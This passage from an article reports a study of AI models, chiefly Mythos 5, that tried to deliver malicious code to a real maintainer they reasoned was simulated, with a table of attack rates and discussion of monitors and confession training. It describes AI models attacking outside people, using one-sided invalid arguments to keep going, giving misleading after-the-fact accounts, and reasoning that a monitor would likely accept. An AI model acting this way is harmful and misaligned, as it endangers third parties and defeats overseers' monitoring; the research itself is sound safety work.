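This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation, though one version of it could still be true. The additions changed what Mythos 5 answered when asked, but they may not always have changed what it assumed while working. In some runs, its reasoning still treated the maintainer as simulated after the summary had stated the opposite. That mistaken assumption might have contributed to the attack, but the evidence available to the model didn't justify the assumption. Either way, the model's answer to a direct question was a poor guide to what it would do.

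The size of this gap also depended on the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked when they answered that doing so would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear just in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A reviewer who asked only one of these questions could reach a different conclusion about the other models, depending on which one they chose.

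#### Were the reasons biased?

The researchers also examined the models' reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated and listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

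All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 made more of them than Anthropic's less capable models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task. In a review of other incidents, Anthropic similarly reported "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

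The one-sided errors are good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence of a motive. Models take many tests in simulated environments, so Mythos 5 may have had a general tendency to assume that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers could test for this with a task in which the model has to stop if the target is simulated. A general tendency would still produce bad arguments that the target is simulated, while a bias towards finishing the task should produce bad arguments that it is real.

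Asking a model for its reasons afterwards can also suggest an answer to it. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers later asked it what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. A developer who read only those answers might think Mythos 5 had often suspected a test while it was working. Similarly, a model asked why it doubled 48 may think of a reason that played no part in its original answer.

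#### What accounts of misconduct are good for

A model's account can still give developers a useful warning. In the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't complete an attack, they checked its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
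|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe in the middle column, but the last column suggests that GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Järviniemi and colleagues call these results only indicative, because models often gave several reasons. A researcher could test whether GPT-5.5 would attack by removing the obstacles and running the scenarios again.

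The more acceptable reasons also need testing. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. They may have stopped because they thought someone was assessing their conduct, even when their reasoning mentioned scope or harm. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated.

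Misleading accounts are most dangerous when an automated monitor accepts them. After an earlier incident, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions. A monitor could instead judge the actions before reading the reasoning, then check any excuse against the evidence. This would produce more false alarms, since the excuse is sometimes valid.

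Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated. They also acknowledge that their study relies heavily on reasoning and answers from the models under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify these. Yet they could hardly have investigated the incident without them, since the word "personas" gave them a hypothesis, which they tested with replays.

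In 2025, OpenAI worked on another approach, called confessions, which trains models to report their own misconduct. If a confession earns a reward for honesty and can't reduce the reward for the task, the model has less to gain from hiding a shortcut. But grading a confession requires knowing what the model did, which is easiest when researchers have deliberately built an opportunity for misconduct into the task. A model trained this way might learn to confess familiar kinds of misconduct and miss others.

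A model also can't admit to misconduct that it doesn't recognise as misconduct. If Mythos 5 treated its attack as a legitimate part of the exercise, it might have described every step accurately without admitting to any misconduct. That description would help investigators establish what happened, but they would still have to replay the scenario to find out why.
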